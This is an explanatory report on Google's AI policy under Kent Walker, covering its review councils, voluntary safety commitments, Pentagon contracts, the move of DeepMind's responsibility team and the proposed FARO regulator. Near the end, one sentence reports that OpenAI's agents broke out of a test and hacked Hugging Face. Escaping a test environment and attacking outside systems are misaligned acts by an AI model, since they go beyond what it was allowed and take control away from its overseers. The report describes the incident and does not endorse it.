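# Kent Walker and Google's positions on AI policy

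## Kent Walker's job and the "bold and responsible" argument

Kent Walker is president of global affairs at Google and its parent company, Alphabet. He was a federal prosecutor and then a company lawyer at Netscape, AOL and eBay before joining Google as general counsel in 2006. According to Google's staff profile, *Kent Walker*, he now oversees the company's dealings with governments around the world. On artificial intelligence, that means telling legislators and regulators which rules Google would accept, which it opposes and what it will do voluntarily.

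Walker's division, also called global affairs, does much more than lobby. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank that hosted Walker for a conversation on governing AI, lists public policy, legal, regulatory and compliance work among Walker's responsibilities. The list also includes philanthropy, "content trust and safety" (the rules on what users may post and what products may show) and "responsible innovation", Google's term for checking new technology against the company's own ethical standards. Walker therefore argues in public that Google can be trusted with AI and also oversees some of the work meant to make it trustworthy. Whether those two tasks belong together is an old question at Google, and it became public in August 2026.

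### The review council

In June 2018, after employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published its AI Principles, which set out what it would and would not build. 9to5Google (2019) described three layers of review for applying them. A "responsible innovation team" did the daily work and the first assessment of each project. Senior experts from across Alphabet and a council of senior executives took the hardest cases. Walker chaired the council, which Google first called the Advanced Technology Review Council and later the AI Responsibility Council.

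According to Google, any team could ask for advice, and reviewers also monitored new research papers and product ideas. They weighed the likely benefits and harms, checked how Google had decided similar cases, and consulted specialists in privacy, security and fairness. The reviewers then usually decided themselves whether the company should go ahead. Executives stepped in when a decision might affect several products, and their ruling could become a precedent for later reviews.

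In one recorded ruling, in 2020, the council, then made up of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, held back new services that infer emotion from faces, partly because facial cues are associated with different feelings in different cultures. A 2021 Reuters report, carried by NDTV Gadgets 360, said that a committee in Google's cloud business then re-examined a tool, on sale since 2015, that sorted photographs into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The committee blocked 13 more emotions that the cloud unit had planned to add. The report also described a second cloud committee, of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, which voted unanimously against building a system to judge borrowers' creditworthiness for a financial firm. The system would have learned from past lending and might have repeated its discrimination. Google's cloud unit thought that market could be worth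 billions of dollars a year.

These vetoes were real, but Google chose to describe them to a reporter, and it is hard to know how typical they are. Walker said of the early reviews that most cases "have aligned with the principles", WinBuzzer reported. By 2023 the number of reviews had more than doubled in a year, to over 500, according to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023). Google has published such totals and selected case studies, but not the council's minutes or votes. When it announced the review structure, it did not say who led the groups, as 9to5Google noted at the time. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how often the council said no, or whether it ever stopped a product that mattered to Google's revenue.

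In March 2019, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019) announced a panel of outside experts to complement Google's internal structure. Employees objected to one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, and Google dissolved the panel nine days after announcing it, saying that it would find "different ways" of getting outside opinions. That left Google's executives judging the company's own projects. Jascha Galaski of the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, an advocacy group, told Reuters in 2021 that a truly transparent and independent company committee might be the best solution but was unrealistic to expect, and called for external oversight instead.

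### "Bold and responsible"

Walker's division now uses the slogan "bold and responsible" with governments, but it came from elsewhere in the company. In January 2023, weeks after OpenAI's ChatGPT had surprised Google, five executives signed a position paper, *Why we focus on AI (and to what end)*. The Decoder lists them as chief executive Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis of the AI laboratory DeepMind, James Manyika, who handled technology and society, and the engineers Jeff Dean and Marian Croak. Walker did not sign it. The paper warned of AI's risks and accepted that Google bore some responsibility for them. Pichai used the words "bold and responsible" in February 2023, when he announced Google's chatbot Bard, and again in April, when Google merged its two main AI research groups into Google DeepMind to ensure "the bold and responsible development of general AI". Google's page for policymakers,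 *Our views on AI Policy*, still has "boldly and responsibly" beside a progress report from February 2026.

The argument behind the slogan is roughly that AI will bring very large benefits, as a general-purpose technology that Walker has compared to electricity. It also carries real risks, from biased decisions to help for criminals and hostile states. On this view, holding AI back would give up the benefits and leave the field to others who are less careful. Companies should therefore build quickly and add safeguards as they go, while governments regulate particular dangers rather than the technology as a whole.

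Walker (2023) turned this into a programme for governments in a May post that introduced a Google white paper on AI policy. The post opens with AI's benefits for science, business and the lives of billions of people, then groups its requests under opportunity, responsibility and security. Under opportunity, Google asked governments to invest in research, keep the law friendly to innovation and prepare workers for changes in their jobs. Under responsibility, it asked for shared technical standards and regulation in proportion to risk, so that a system used in medicine would face more scrutiny than one that suggests songs. The security section dealt with malicious use, and in it Google was open to governments considering new export controls on some AI software. Walker rejected calls to halt AI's advance, arguing that a halt was unlikely to work and likely to deprive society of much of what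 AI could offer. The best-known appeal of that spring, an open letter in March with thousands of signatures, had asked only for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model.

The argument depends most on the step from "the benefits are large" to "build quickly". Most of those benefits would still be there if they arrived a year later. The case for speed therefore requires that delay itself does harm, either because people suffer in the meantime from problems that AI could have solved or because a less scrupulous developer gets there first. Google relies on both claims. In its *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022), Google told its reviewers to count the harm of *not* launching a product, and gave the example of software that helps specialists diagnose disease. The point is fair for a diagnostic tool but weaker for a chatbot released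 to match a rival's, and the "bold and responsible" slogan covers both.

Critics also make a more basic complaint that "bold and responsible" provides no rule for cases where the two conflict. Shareholders made a version of this complaint in a proposal published by the Investor Alliance for Human Rights (2024). They pointed to tensions between Alphabet's AI Principles and its financial goals, and asked for a board committee to take explicit responsibility for overseeing AI and ensuring that management fully implemented the principles.

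Google's principles, as they stood in 2023, included something like a rule that the company would proceed where the likely benefits "substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides". The 2022 update defines risk as the magnitude of a harm multiplied by its likelihood and frequency, and has reviewers estimate it first as if no safeguards existed. This is a reasonable way to assess a product, but Google supplies every number in the calculation and decides what "substantially" means.

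Google's handling of models that generate images from text shows how much room "bold and responsible" leaves for judgment. In 2022 reviewers barred two such models, Parti and Imagen, from generating people, even in internal tests, because of the danger of deepfakes, violent images and pornography. Staff who tried the models were disappointed, especially since competitors' models could generate people. Google's researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces, showed that existing software could detect and block the photorealistic ones, and narrowed the ban to those. The company still didn't release Imagen to the public, partly because it tended to produce people with lighter skin. A year later Google weighed deepfakes and misinformation against the value of realistic pictures of people to small businesses and creators, and decided to make the technology available with filters and strict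 testing. Google had reasons for each decision, and its early caution was real, but the limits only loosened, and the formula doesn't specify how much a competitor's looser limits should count.

Google's fullest answer to the complaint came from Manyika, who conceded at the company's developer conference in May 2023 that there is a natural tension between boldness and responsibility, but argued that a company can only be bold in the long run if it is responsible from the start. Walker's agenda of the same month lists opportunity, responsibility and security without ranking them. Manyika's argument works where carelessness would hurt Google itself, as when a faulty product drives customers away. Where the harm falls on other people, or a rival gains by moving first, a company's long-run interest may well favour haste. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois, told Reuters in 2021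 that companies asked to give up profit for social goals will point to their shareholders and competitors, so the rules have to come from the law.

Google did choose caution on elections. On September 18, 2024, Walker testified before the Senate Intelligence Committee about foreign threats to that year's American elections, alongside Brad Smith of Microsoft and Nick Clegg of Meta. By then Google had restricted which election questions its chatbot, Gemini, would answer, and it required advertisers to disclose realistic synthetic images and voices in election ads. Google had adopted both measures voluntarily and could drop them on its own.

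### Who else speaks for Google

Reporters and officials treat what Walker and several other executives with different roles say about AI as Google's position. Pichai runs the company and sets its general line, including the often-repeated remark that AI is "too important not to regulate, and too important not to regulate ...". Manyika has spoken mostly about research and AI's effects on society. Fortune (2023) reported that Manyika, already senior vice president of technology and society, would also take over Google Research that spring.

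Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, speaks as a scientist about where the technology is heading. That role grew in August 2026, when he and Pichai announced in messages to staff, titled *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of DeepMind and become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. This was meant to give him time to shape the future of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Hassabis wrote that AGI felt "close at hand". Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the laboratory and now reports to Pichai.

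DeepMind has also had its own policy staff. Stanford University's *Tom Lue*, a speaker's biography, describes Lue as the DeepMind vice president in charge of its legal, public policy and frontier safety teams ("frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models of the day). A warning from Hassabis about AGI is therefore different from a request by Walker's division for a clause in a bill, and does not commit Google to making such a request.

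### The transfer of the responsibility team

The August changes came when Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro model was months late, several leading researchers had left for competitors, and multiple employees had said publicly that they resigned over an April agreement giving the Pentagon use of Google's technology, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026). Later that month Erin Woo of the Wall Street Journal, who had seen an internal email, reported that Google would also move DeepMind's AI responsibility team, about 90 people under Helen King, into global affairs. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) put the move in early September.

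The team does some of the most sensitive work at the company. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, the whistleblower support organisation's account of the Journal's report, says that the team tests models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. The tests check whether a model would give useful help to someone trying to build such a weapon. The team also studies how people interact with chatbots, including the psychological effects.

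The team's members worried that testers who no longer worked alongside Gemini's developers might not hear what they were building, and so might not know which questions to ask. They also worried that the team might be less independent, since it would now belong to the division that lobbies for Google. Some members asked to move to research groups that were staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team into the unit that runs* (Drecksler, 2026) also takes this detail from the Journal.

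Google denied that its safety work would suffer. It said that many of its teams work on safety and responsibility, and that bringing them closer together was "strengthening their ability to inform safety for our models and products". This addressed how the safety teams work with one another, but the staff had complained about their distance from the people who build the models. Google had agreed with them on that point two years earlier, when it moved its Responsible AI researchers into DeepMind so that they would be "closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to its 2024 announcement, *Building for our AI future*.

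Google could have made a better case for the transfer. A safety team inside DeepMind answers to managers who want to ship Gemini, and a company that takes auditing seriously does not let a department appoint its own auditors. Google reasoned similarly in 2022, when it moved the Responsible Innovation team, which ran the reviews under the AI Principles, into its Office of Compliance and Integrity. It called the move a "milestone" and said it would make governance more centralised across all products. Walker was also responsible for compliance, so the 2026 transfer repeats an older pattern.

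The problem with the auditing argument is that the team moved to global affairs, which has to persuade governments that Google's safeguards are adequate and that the law need not go much further. A finding that a new model gives real help with a biological weapon would make that harder, and the people who make such findings now work for the same executive as the people who make Google's case to governments. This does not show that anyone has suppressed or softened a result, but the arrangement depends on protections that an outsider would want to see in writing, such as a right to test models before release and a way to report to the board without going through Walker. Google has published no such terms for the team, and as of December 2026 there is no public evidence on whether the team's access to Gemini's developers has narrowed.

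If it has, the news may be slow to come out. In November 2026, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* (Wilkins, 2026) summarised a Washington Post report on non-disparagement agreements at DeepMind. Many of its London staff had signed these agreements, which forbid them to criticise the company, as a condition of employment. Dozens of employees had joined an internal discussion of the clause, and some compared it to Orwell's *1984*. Google probably could not enforce the clause against a whistleblower, and probably would not try. One employee thought this hardly mattered, because the purpose was "to basically intimidate people". The public knows about the responsibility team's objections only because somebody let the Journal see an internal email and the message-board discussions.

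## Google's voluntary promises and whether it kept them

On July 21, 2023, Walker represented Google at the White House, where he and executives of six other companies promised President Biden that they would develop AI safely. *White House, Tech Leaders Agree on Safe AI Practices* (Yao, 2023) lists the other six as Amazon, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. These were voluntary commitments, public promises that no AI-specific law requires a company to make or keep. Google had made such promises before, notably about weapons, and has made more since. It publishes little about its internal reviews, so outsiders have mostly had to judge it by these promises.

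### The White House commitments

Google argued that making promises before legislators had acted would help governments. In *Our commitment to advancing bold and responsible AI, together*, it described the promises as support for the efforts of the G7, the OECD and national governments. Later that year, in *Fulfilling the Voluntary Industry Commitments on AI*, it hoped they would become "a strong foundation for national and international efforts". A company can also start on promises at once, which mattered when Congress had passed no general AI law. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, add that voluntary measures let companies try different methods, pursue goals other than avoiding legal risk, and use one approach in many countries. The signers intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same issues.

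The same researchers give the case against voluntary commitments. Nobody fines a company for breaking one, and often nobody checks whether the company has kept it. A company can sign and do nothing, or do only the easy part, and still look responsible. Competition makes this worse, because a rival that skips careful testing can release its model sooner without penalty.

Wang and colleagues used the wording of the eight White House promises to write 30 yes-or-no tests of what the companies had done. They applied the tests to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. The table lists the promises in plain words, with Google's score on each.

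| Promise | Can outsiders check it? | Google | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have staff and outside experts attack models to find dangers | Only from what the company publishes | 67% | 35% |
| Share information about dangers with companies and governments | Hardly | 75% | 53% |
| Protect unreleased models from theft | Hardly | 33% | 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | Yes, from the published terms | 50% | 34% |
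| Mark AI-made sound and pictures | Yes, by testing the product | 100% | 92% |
| Publish what models can do, their limits and proper uses | Yes | 86% | 64% |
| Study harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy | In part, from published research | 100% | 55% |
| Build AI for problems such as disease and climate change | In part | 67% | 35% |

Google passed 23 of the 30 tests, or 76.7%. That put it third, behind OpenAI (83.3%) and Anthropic (80.0%), and well above the average of 53.3%. Two of the researchers independently scored every company, agreed on about three quarters of the 480 judgments, and settled the rest with their co-authors. They accepted only evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024.

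Google's weakest area was protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without Google's safeguards. Google earned a point for limiting access to staff who need it, but none for its wider security practices or for a programme to detect insider threats. Most companies did even worse. The paper gives the average score as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, because Palantir has full marks in the table of scores but zero in the text.

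Google's existing rewards for finding security flaws covered its AI systems, but the researchers found no qualifying bounty, contest or prize for reporting problems such as unsafe behaviour. Google also lost points because its published tests did not cover every danger named in the promise, and because it showed no evidence of privately sharing information with the US government, as OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to do.

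A zero in this study means that a company did not publish sufficient evidence, so the scores measure disclosure better than conduct. Google may well have an insider-threat programme that it prefers not to describe. But its own account of its progress doesn't inspire much confidence on the weak points. Google reported together on its promises to protect model weights and to reward outside reporting. It listed a general security framework, internal controls and $12 million in rewards to people who had tested its products, but no insider-threat programme. For its promise to share information about dangerous capabilities, it listed a safety kiosk for its Bard chatbot at a conference of state legislators.

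Only Google and Inflection got credit for empowering their trust and safety teams, in Google's case partly because safety assessments were part of the process before a model's launch. This was one of Google's better marks, but it may need reassessing because it predates the 2026 transfer of DeepMind's responsibility team into Walker's division.

### The Frontier Model Forum

In the same month as the White House meeting, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association that works on frontier model safety. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Google said the Forum's task was to develop standards and benchmarks for new safety and security problems, and counted its participation towards two of the White House promises, on testing and on sharing information. The Forum has published technical reports on how companies can implement their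 safety frameworks.

The Forum's six members took the top six places in the study by Wang and colleagues, averaging 74.4% compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. This is weak evidence that membership improves a company's behaviour, because the members include the best-known developers of frontier models, which have the staff to write safety documents and the most reason to publish them. The researchers also gave most of the members some of their points for sharing information about risks simply because they belonged to the Forum, although what members tell each other is private.

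### The Seoul promise and Gemini 2.5 Pro

The next promises came out of a series of international summits. In November 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain, 29 governments signed a declaration on AI safety that was not open to companies. Google later gave Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI, access to some of its most capable models, according to Google's *How we’re partnering with the industry, governments and civil society*. In the same document, Google backed the G7's voluntary code of conduct for AI developers.

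At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Google and 15 other companies went further by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework defining the levels of risk it would consider intolerable and explaining how it would test whether a model was approaching them and what it would do then. If no safeguard could keep the risk below those levels, the company would not develop or release the model. The companies also promised to explain how, if at all, outsiders such as governments took part in assessing the risks.

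Google's version is its Frontier Safety Framework. It sets thresholds, called "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without added protection, for instance by helping with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Google tests a new model against each threshold, adds safeguards where it thinks they are necessary, and then decides whether the model is safe to release. A launch review forum inside DeepMind makes that decision, so Google has promised to follow a procedure but judges the result itself. The companies were due to publish their frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025, which Pichai attended for Google.

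The first serious dispute over the Seoul promise came a few weeks after Paris. On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" model without a model card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, limits and testing. On April 9, Fortune (2025) contrasted the missing card with Google's Seoul promise and the G7 code, both of which call for public reporting of a model's capabilities and limits. Google replied that the model had been tested before release and that a report was coming.

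Google published the card on April 16, 22 days after the release. PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, records that the first version did not mention testing by outsiders. On April 28 Google added a mention of "third party external testers" without naming them. It published further technical reports up to June, again without naming the testers or saying whether any government had taken part.

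On August 29, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of violating international pledges, in an open letter released by PauseAI's British branch. The signers included Des Browne, a former defence secretary, and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords who campaigns on digital rights. They wrote that releasing Gemini 2.5 without details of its safety testing "sets a dangerous precedent". They also objected to the thin model card and to Google's refusal to confirm whether the British institute, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, had tested the model. Google told Fortune (2025) that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said that its models underwent "rigorous safety checks", including by the institute and other outside testers, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception".

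The complaint about lateness is fair, but the delay is hard to call a breach of the letter of the promise, since the Seoul text gives no deadline for reporting on each new model. The "experimental" label is a poor excuse, because anyone could use the model, and the preview version that finally came with a model card was, by PauseAI's account, essentially the same one. The complaint about outside testing is stronger. Google had promised to explain whether governments were involved, and for months it would not answer that question. When it did answer, it left out that the institute had received the model only after the public release, a detail it gave to *Time* magazine. Testing that late can still find faults, but it cannot affect the decision to release the model.

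Google did better with Gemini 3 in late 2025. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the company published a report at launch explaining how it had tested the model against its thresholds and why it considered the model safe enough to release. It gave the British institute early access and named several independent testers, including Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode. These steps answer the main complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Criticism may not have been the only reason for the change, since the EU's AI Act had by then begun to require documentation from developers of such models.

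### The pledge on weapons

Google made its best-known promise before all of these, in its AI Principles of June 2018. Under the heading "AI applications we will not pursue", the principles ruled out weapons and other technology made mainly to injure people, as well as surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms", as quoted in The Star's *Google pledge against using AI for weapons vanishes* (2025). Google also decided not to renew Project Maven, the drone-footage contract that employees had protested against. But when Pichai announced the principles, he said that Google would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity, training and veterans' healthcare.

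On February 4, 2025, Google removed the list. *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025) reported that a spokesperson answered questions about the change by pointing to a new blog post, in which Manyika and Hassabis argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that countries were competing for that lead. The new principles refer to human oversight, international law and human rights, but no longer name anything that Google will not build. Two weeks later, Senator Markey's office (2025) wrote to Pichai that the revision raised "more questions than answers" about which technologies Google would develop.

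Walker defended the revision at a staff meeting that month, saying it was in keeping with changes in geopolitics (HR Grapevine, 2025). His explanation has some merit, because war in Europe and competition with China had changed many people's views of defence work since 2018. But those changes justify working with democratic armed forces, which the old principles allowed. They don't explain why Google could no longer rule out any particular weapon or kind of surveillance.

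The military work grew quickly after that. In July 2025, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025) announced a Pentagon contract worth up to that amount. Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI received similar contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) drew on more than 400 pages of documents The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies had agreed to build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for purposes ranging from "warfighting" to logistics, and to exchange information with the Pentagon during the work. By March 2026, The Next Web reported, Google's Gemini agents were available to the Pentagon's three million staff on unclassified systems.

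The agreement of April 27, 2026 extended this to classified work. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) described it as an amendment to Google's existing contract, with access to Google's models through an API, which lets one program use another. The Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract* cited people who knew the terms as saying that the Pentagon may use the technology for "any lawful governmental purpose". The contract describes Google's AI as "not intended for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without human control, which is weaker than a ban, and Google has no right to veto how the government uses it. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported that the deal was more permissive than OpenAI's.

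In a memo to staff the next day, quoted by the Financial Times, Walker wrote that Google had "proudly worked with defence departments" since its earliest days. He argued that staying engaged with governments on national security would help democracies benefit from responsible technology. He pointed to earlier classified work on cybersecurity, translation for diplomats and healthcare for veterans. He also noted that governments could already run openly available AI on their own systems for national security.

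Walker's examples of cybersecurity and veterans' healthcare cannot show that Google needed to accept "any lawful governmental purpose" in 2026, because both were already on Pichai's 2018 list of acceptable military work. His point about open software is better, since the Pentagon would still have had AI if Google had refused. But it would have lacked Gemini, which it evidently thought worth having.

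Walker also wrote in the memo that AI was "not appropriate" for mass domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and that Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs". The second phrase ties Google's standard to what its competitors accept, which is close to what critics of voluntary commitments had predicted. Those competitors were under pressure themselves. Anthropic had refused to sign without a guarantee against mass domestic surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons, and the government moved to cancel its contracts.

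Google had withdrawn its 2018 pledge 14 months before signing, so the signing did not break it. The Next Web reported that Google had also pulled out of a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms, which showed some restraint. Whether Google had broken the pledge or withdrawn it made little difference to employees who had relied on it. More than 560 of them wrote to Pichai on the day of the signing to urge him to walk away from the talks. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, a researcher who had campaigned against the deal inside the company, recalls that senior managers had insisted Google would not give in. Turner also recalls that Hassabis maintained after the signing that the AI Principles "haven't changed".

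In 2018 a protest was enough to end a contract. This time Google's leaders refused to back down, as Fortune (2026) observed, and some opponents began demanding more transparency and better oversight of how the military uses Google's products. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain asked the company to recognise two unions, according to AFP's *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (2026). Others left, including Sofia Liguori, whom Biddle (2026) interviewed in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Liguori, an engineer, had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids more efficiently. She stopped work the day after Google announced the agreement, using sick leave and holiday, and resigned in October.

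## Google's positions on American AI law

For years Google told American officials that AI did not need a regulator of its own. In June 2026 it proposed one, though only for the most capable models, with AI companies paying for it and helping to manage it.

### What Google asked for before 2026

Google argued in the 2019 white paper *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance* that existing laws, sector regulators and self-regulation would be enough in the vast majority of cases. It wanted governments mainly to provide guidance, for example on how fully a company must explain an AI system's decision, how to judge whether a system is fair, and who is liable when something goes wrong.

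In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a new agency to license powerful models. The next month, in a submission to the Commerce Department, Google argued instead for a "hub-and-spoke" arrangement, in which the department's National Institute of Standards and Technology would be the hub, giving technical advice to the agencies that already regulate banking, medicine and other fields. Google preferred this to a "Department of AI" because AI raises different problems in a bank and in a hospital, and the existing regulators know those businesses.

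Walker repeated the recommendation in June 2024, in a post setting out seven principles. He wanted governments to support responsible innovation, focus on AI's outputs, strike a balance on copyright, fill gaps in existing law, empower existing agencies, adopt the hub-and-spoke model and align their rules with each other. He also endorsed five bills before Congress.

In March 2025, Google submitted comments on the Trump administration's planned AI Action Plan. It asked for a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state laws on frontier models, and for copyright rules that let companies train models on publicly available work. It argued that the deployer, the business that puts a model into a product, is often better placed than the developer to manage the risks, because the developer often cannot see how customers use the model. It also complained that export controls burdened American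 cloud companies, although Walker's 2023 agenda had been open to new controls on some AI software.

Google's positions stayed mostly consistent. It wanted existing regulators to police the uses of AI, and it wanted wide freedom to train on public material. The main position it added was that federal law should preempt state AI laws.

### Preemption and the state bills

Supporters of preemption argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state, so fifty sets of rules multiply the cost of selling it without making it much safer. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called such a patchwork "costly, confusing, and self-defeating". Google also argues that only the federal government has the intelligence needed to judge some of the dangers to national security.

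The states respond that Congress has passed nothing to replace their laws. In May 2025, 40 attorneys general from both parties opposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which House Republicans had put in a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. Google's security argument also applies to only part of the states' work on AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found that state legislatures were concentrating on chatbots and automated decisions, where the federal government has no special knowledge.

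Google's record on individual state bills is mixed. California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. Google sent objections to the bill's sponsor, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar. Two trade groups that Google backs, Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association, opposed SB 53, but they represent many companies, so their opposition does not establish Google's own view.

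In its June 2026 white paper, *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, Google wrote that it had "supported U.S. state legislation requiring frontier AI frameworks", along with transparency and incident reporting. That description would fit SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but Google did not name either. It seems to have been less enthusiastic about a Massachusetts proposal that would require big developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess catastrophic risks. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* placed Google on the opposite side from Anthropic.

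In the white paper, Google also softens its position on preemption, asking only that the federal government "ultimately be the lead jurisdiction" on national security. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares the proposals of five companies and finds no explicit position on preemption in Google's. Anthropic, by contrast, opposes preemption unless the federal law is at least as strict as its own proposals. After the 99–1 vote, Google may have found it easier to ask for federal leadership than for the cancellation of state laws.

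### A regulator for frontier models

Walker (2026) presented the white paper on June 25 as a "middle way" between over-regulation and no regulation. Its main proposal is a frontier AI regulatory organization, or FARO, a private body under federal supervision.

AI companies would fund FARO. Its board would include independent directors and industry representatives, in proportions that Google doesn't specify. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could oversee it. Google's main argument for a private body is that it could pay computer scientists market salaries and change its standards as fast as the models change. FARO's staff could also hold security clearances.

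A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. At first that could mean a model trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Google considers this a poor measure of danger and wants a test of capabilities to replace it promptly. The test would cover a model's ability to meaningfully help with cyberattacks, or to give expert-level help in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would not cover the risk that a model might escape its operators' control.

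FARO would keep a set of standards for building, testing and deploying such models. Until those standards exist, each developer would write its own safety framework, with risk thresholds, safeguards, protection for model weights and a plan for serious incidents. Professional auditors would check once a year whether the company had followed its framework. Google calls this a "procedural" audit. It would not examine the models themselves, though later audits could.

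Google asks for three protections for audited companies. Auditors would work from a standard set of documents, companies could respond to findings and plan corrections before a report became final, and the final report would go only to FARO. The table shows how a hypothetical new model would go through the process.

| Step | What happens | Voluntary or binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Training passes 10^26 operations and the developer joins FARO | Meant to be automatic, but Google names no penalty for staying out |
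| Framework | The developer publishes its safety framework | Meant to be binding, but the developer sets its own thresholds |
| Testing | The developer tests the model for dangerous abilities | Binding only as far as its framework requires, until FARO has standards |
| Government access | Federal agencies get early access if the model breaks new ground in a sensitive security field | Google writes that developers "should" provide it |
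| Attestation | The developer tells FARO that it has followed its framework | Meant to be binding, but Google gives FARO no explicit power to refuse |
| Release | The developer puts the model on the market | The developer's decision |
| Annual audit | An outside firm reports to FARO on whether the developer kept to its framework | Voluntary at first, according to Walker's post |
| Later audits | Auditors test models against FARO's standards | FARO could make these compulsory |

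Google wants FARO to "enforce" safety measures, but it does not explain what would happen to a company that refused to join, attest or accept an audit, and it mentions no fine, suspension or ban. The plan would therefore add less than it first appears to the Seoul commitments of 2024, which already had companies publish frameworks and judge their own models against them. FARO would add an outside check that a company had done what its framework required. This would be useful because a procedural audit should catch a missing model card or an untested threshold, but a company with a weak framework could still pass.

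### How far the comparison with FINRA holds

Google's best-known model for FARO is FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. Federal law requires most brokerages that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals. FARO would need a law forbidding non-members to release frontier models in the United States to have the same power over AI companies. Google has not spelled out such a law.

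Some of Google's other examples support its critics' case better than its own. The body that sets reliability standards for the North American electricity grid relied on voluntary compliance until Congress made its standards enforceable after the 2003 blackout. Congress created the accounting oversight board in 2002 because self-regulation had failed to prevent scandals such as Enron, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members. Google also lists the American Medical Association, but state medical boards, not the association, license doctors.

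Even with compulsory membership, FINRA has a mixed record. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reported Senator Elizabeth Warren's repeated criticism that it favours the brokerages that fund it. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that some large firms find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than obeying the rules. In its first year with the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although a consultancy that advises securities litigators counted at least 13 that deserved the label.

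Capture could be worse in AI. FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can usually discipline one without endangering its budget. FARO would start with perhaps a handful, each paying a large share of the costs and employing many of the people qualified to work there. Frazier and Walker (2026) discussed this objection in July on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast published by the legal site Lawfare. Kevin Frazier, who directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas, asked Walker whether the plan might be another attempt by big technology companies to build a "regulatory moat". Walker called these the right questions and said FARO should learn from earlier bodies about its board, tools and incentives. He then returned to the need for experts and fast-moving standards, without naming a safeguard against capture.

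In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* (2026), Gregory Gondwe, who teaches journalism at the University of Alabama, calls for a board with a public-interest majority, legally required and independently administered funding, public summaries of audits, and limits on officials moving between FARO and the companies. These measures would preserve the expertise and speed that Google wants from a private body. Publishing only summaries would also address Google's reasonable concern that full audit reports could help attackers or reveal trade secrets.

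Frazier also asked whether FARO was too timid. Not long before, OpenAI's AI agents had broken out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and some people in Washington were talking about "kill switches". Walker replied that FARO would complement testing by national laboratories and classified agencies, and that the aim was to build safe models to avoid the "break glass" moment. He did not say in this reply what FARO could do if a company had already built an unsafe model.

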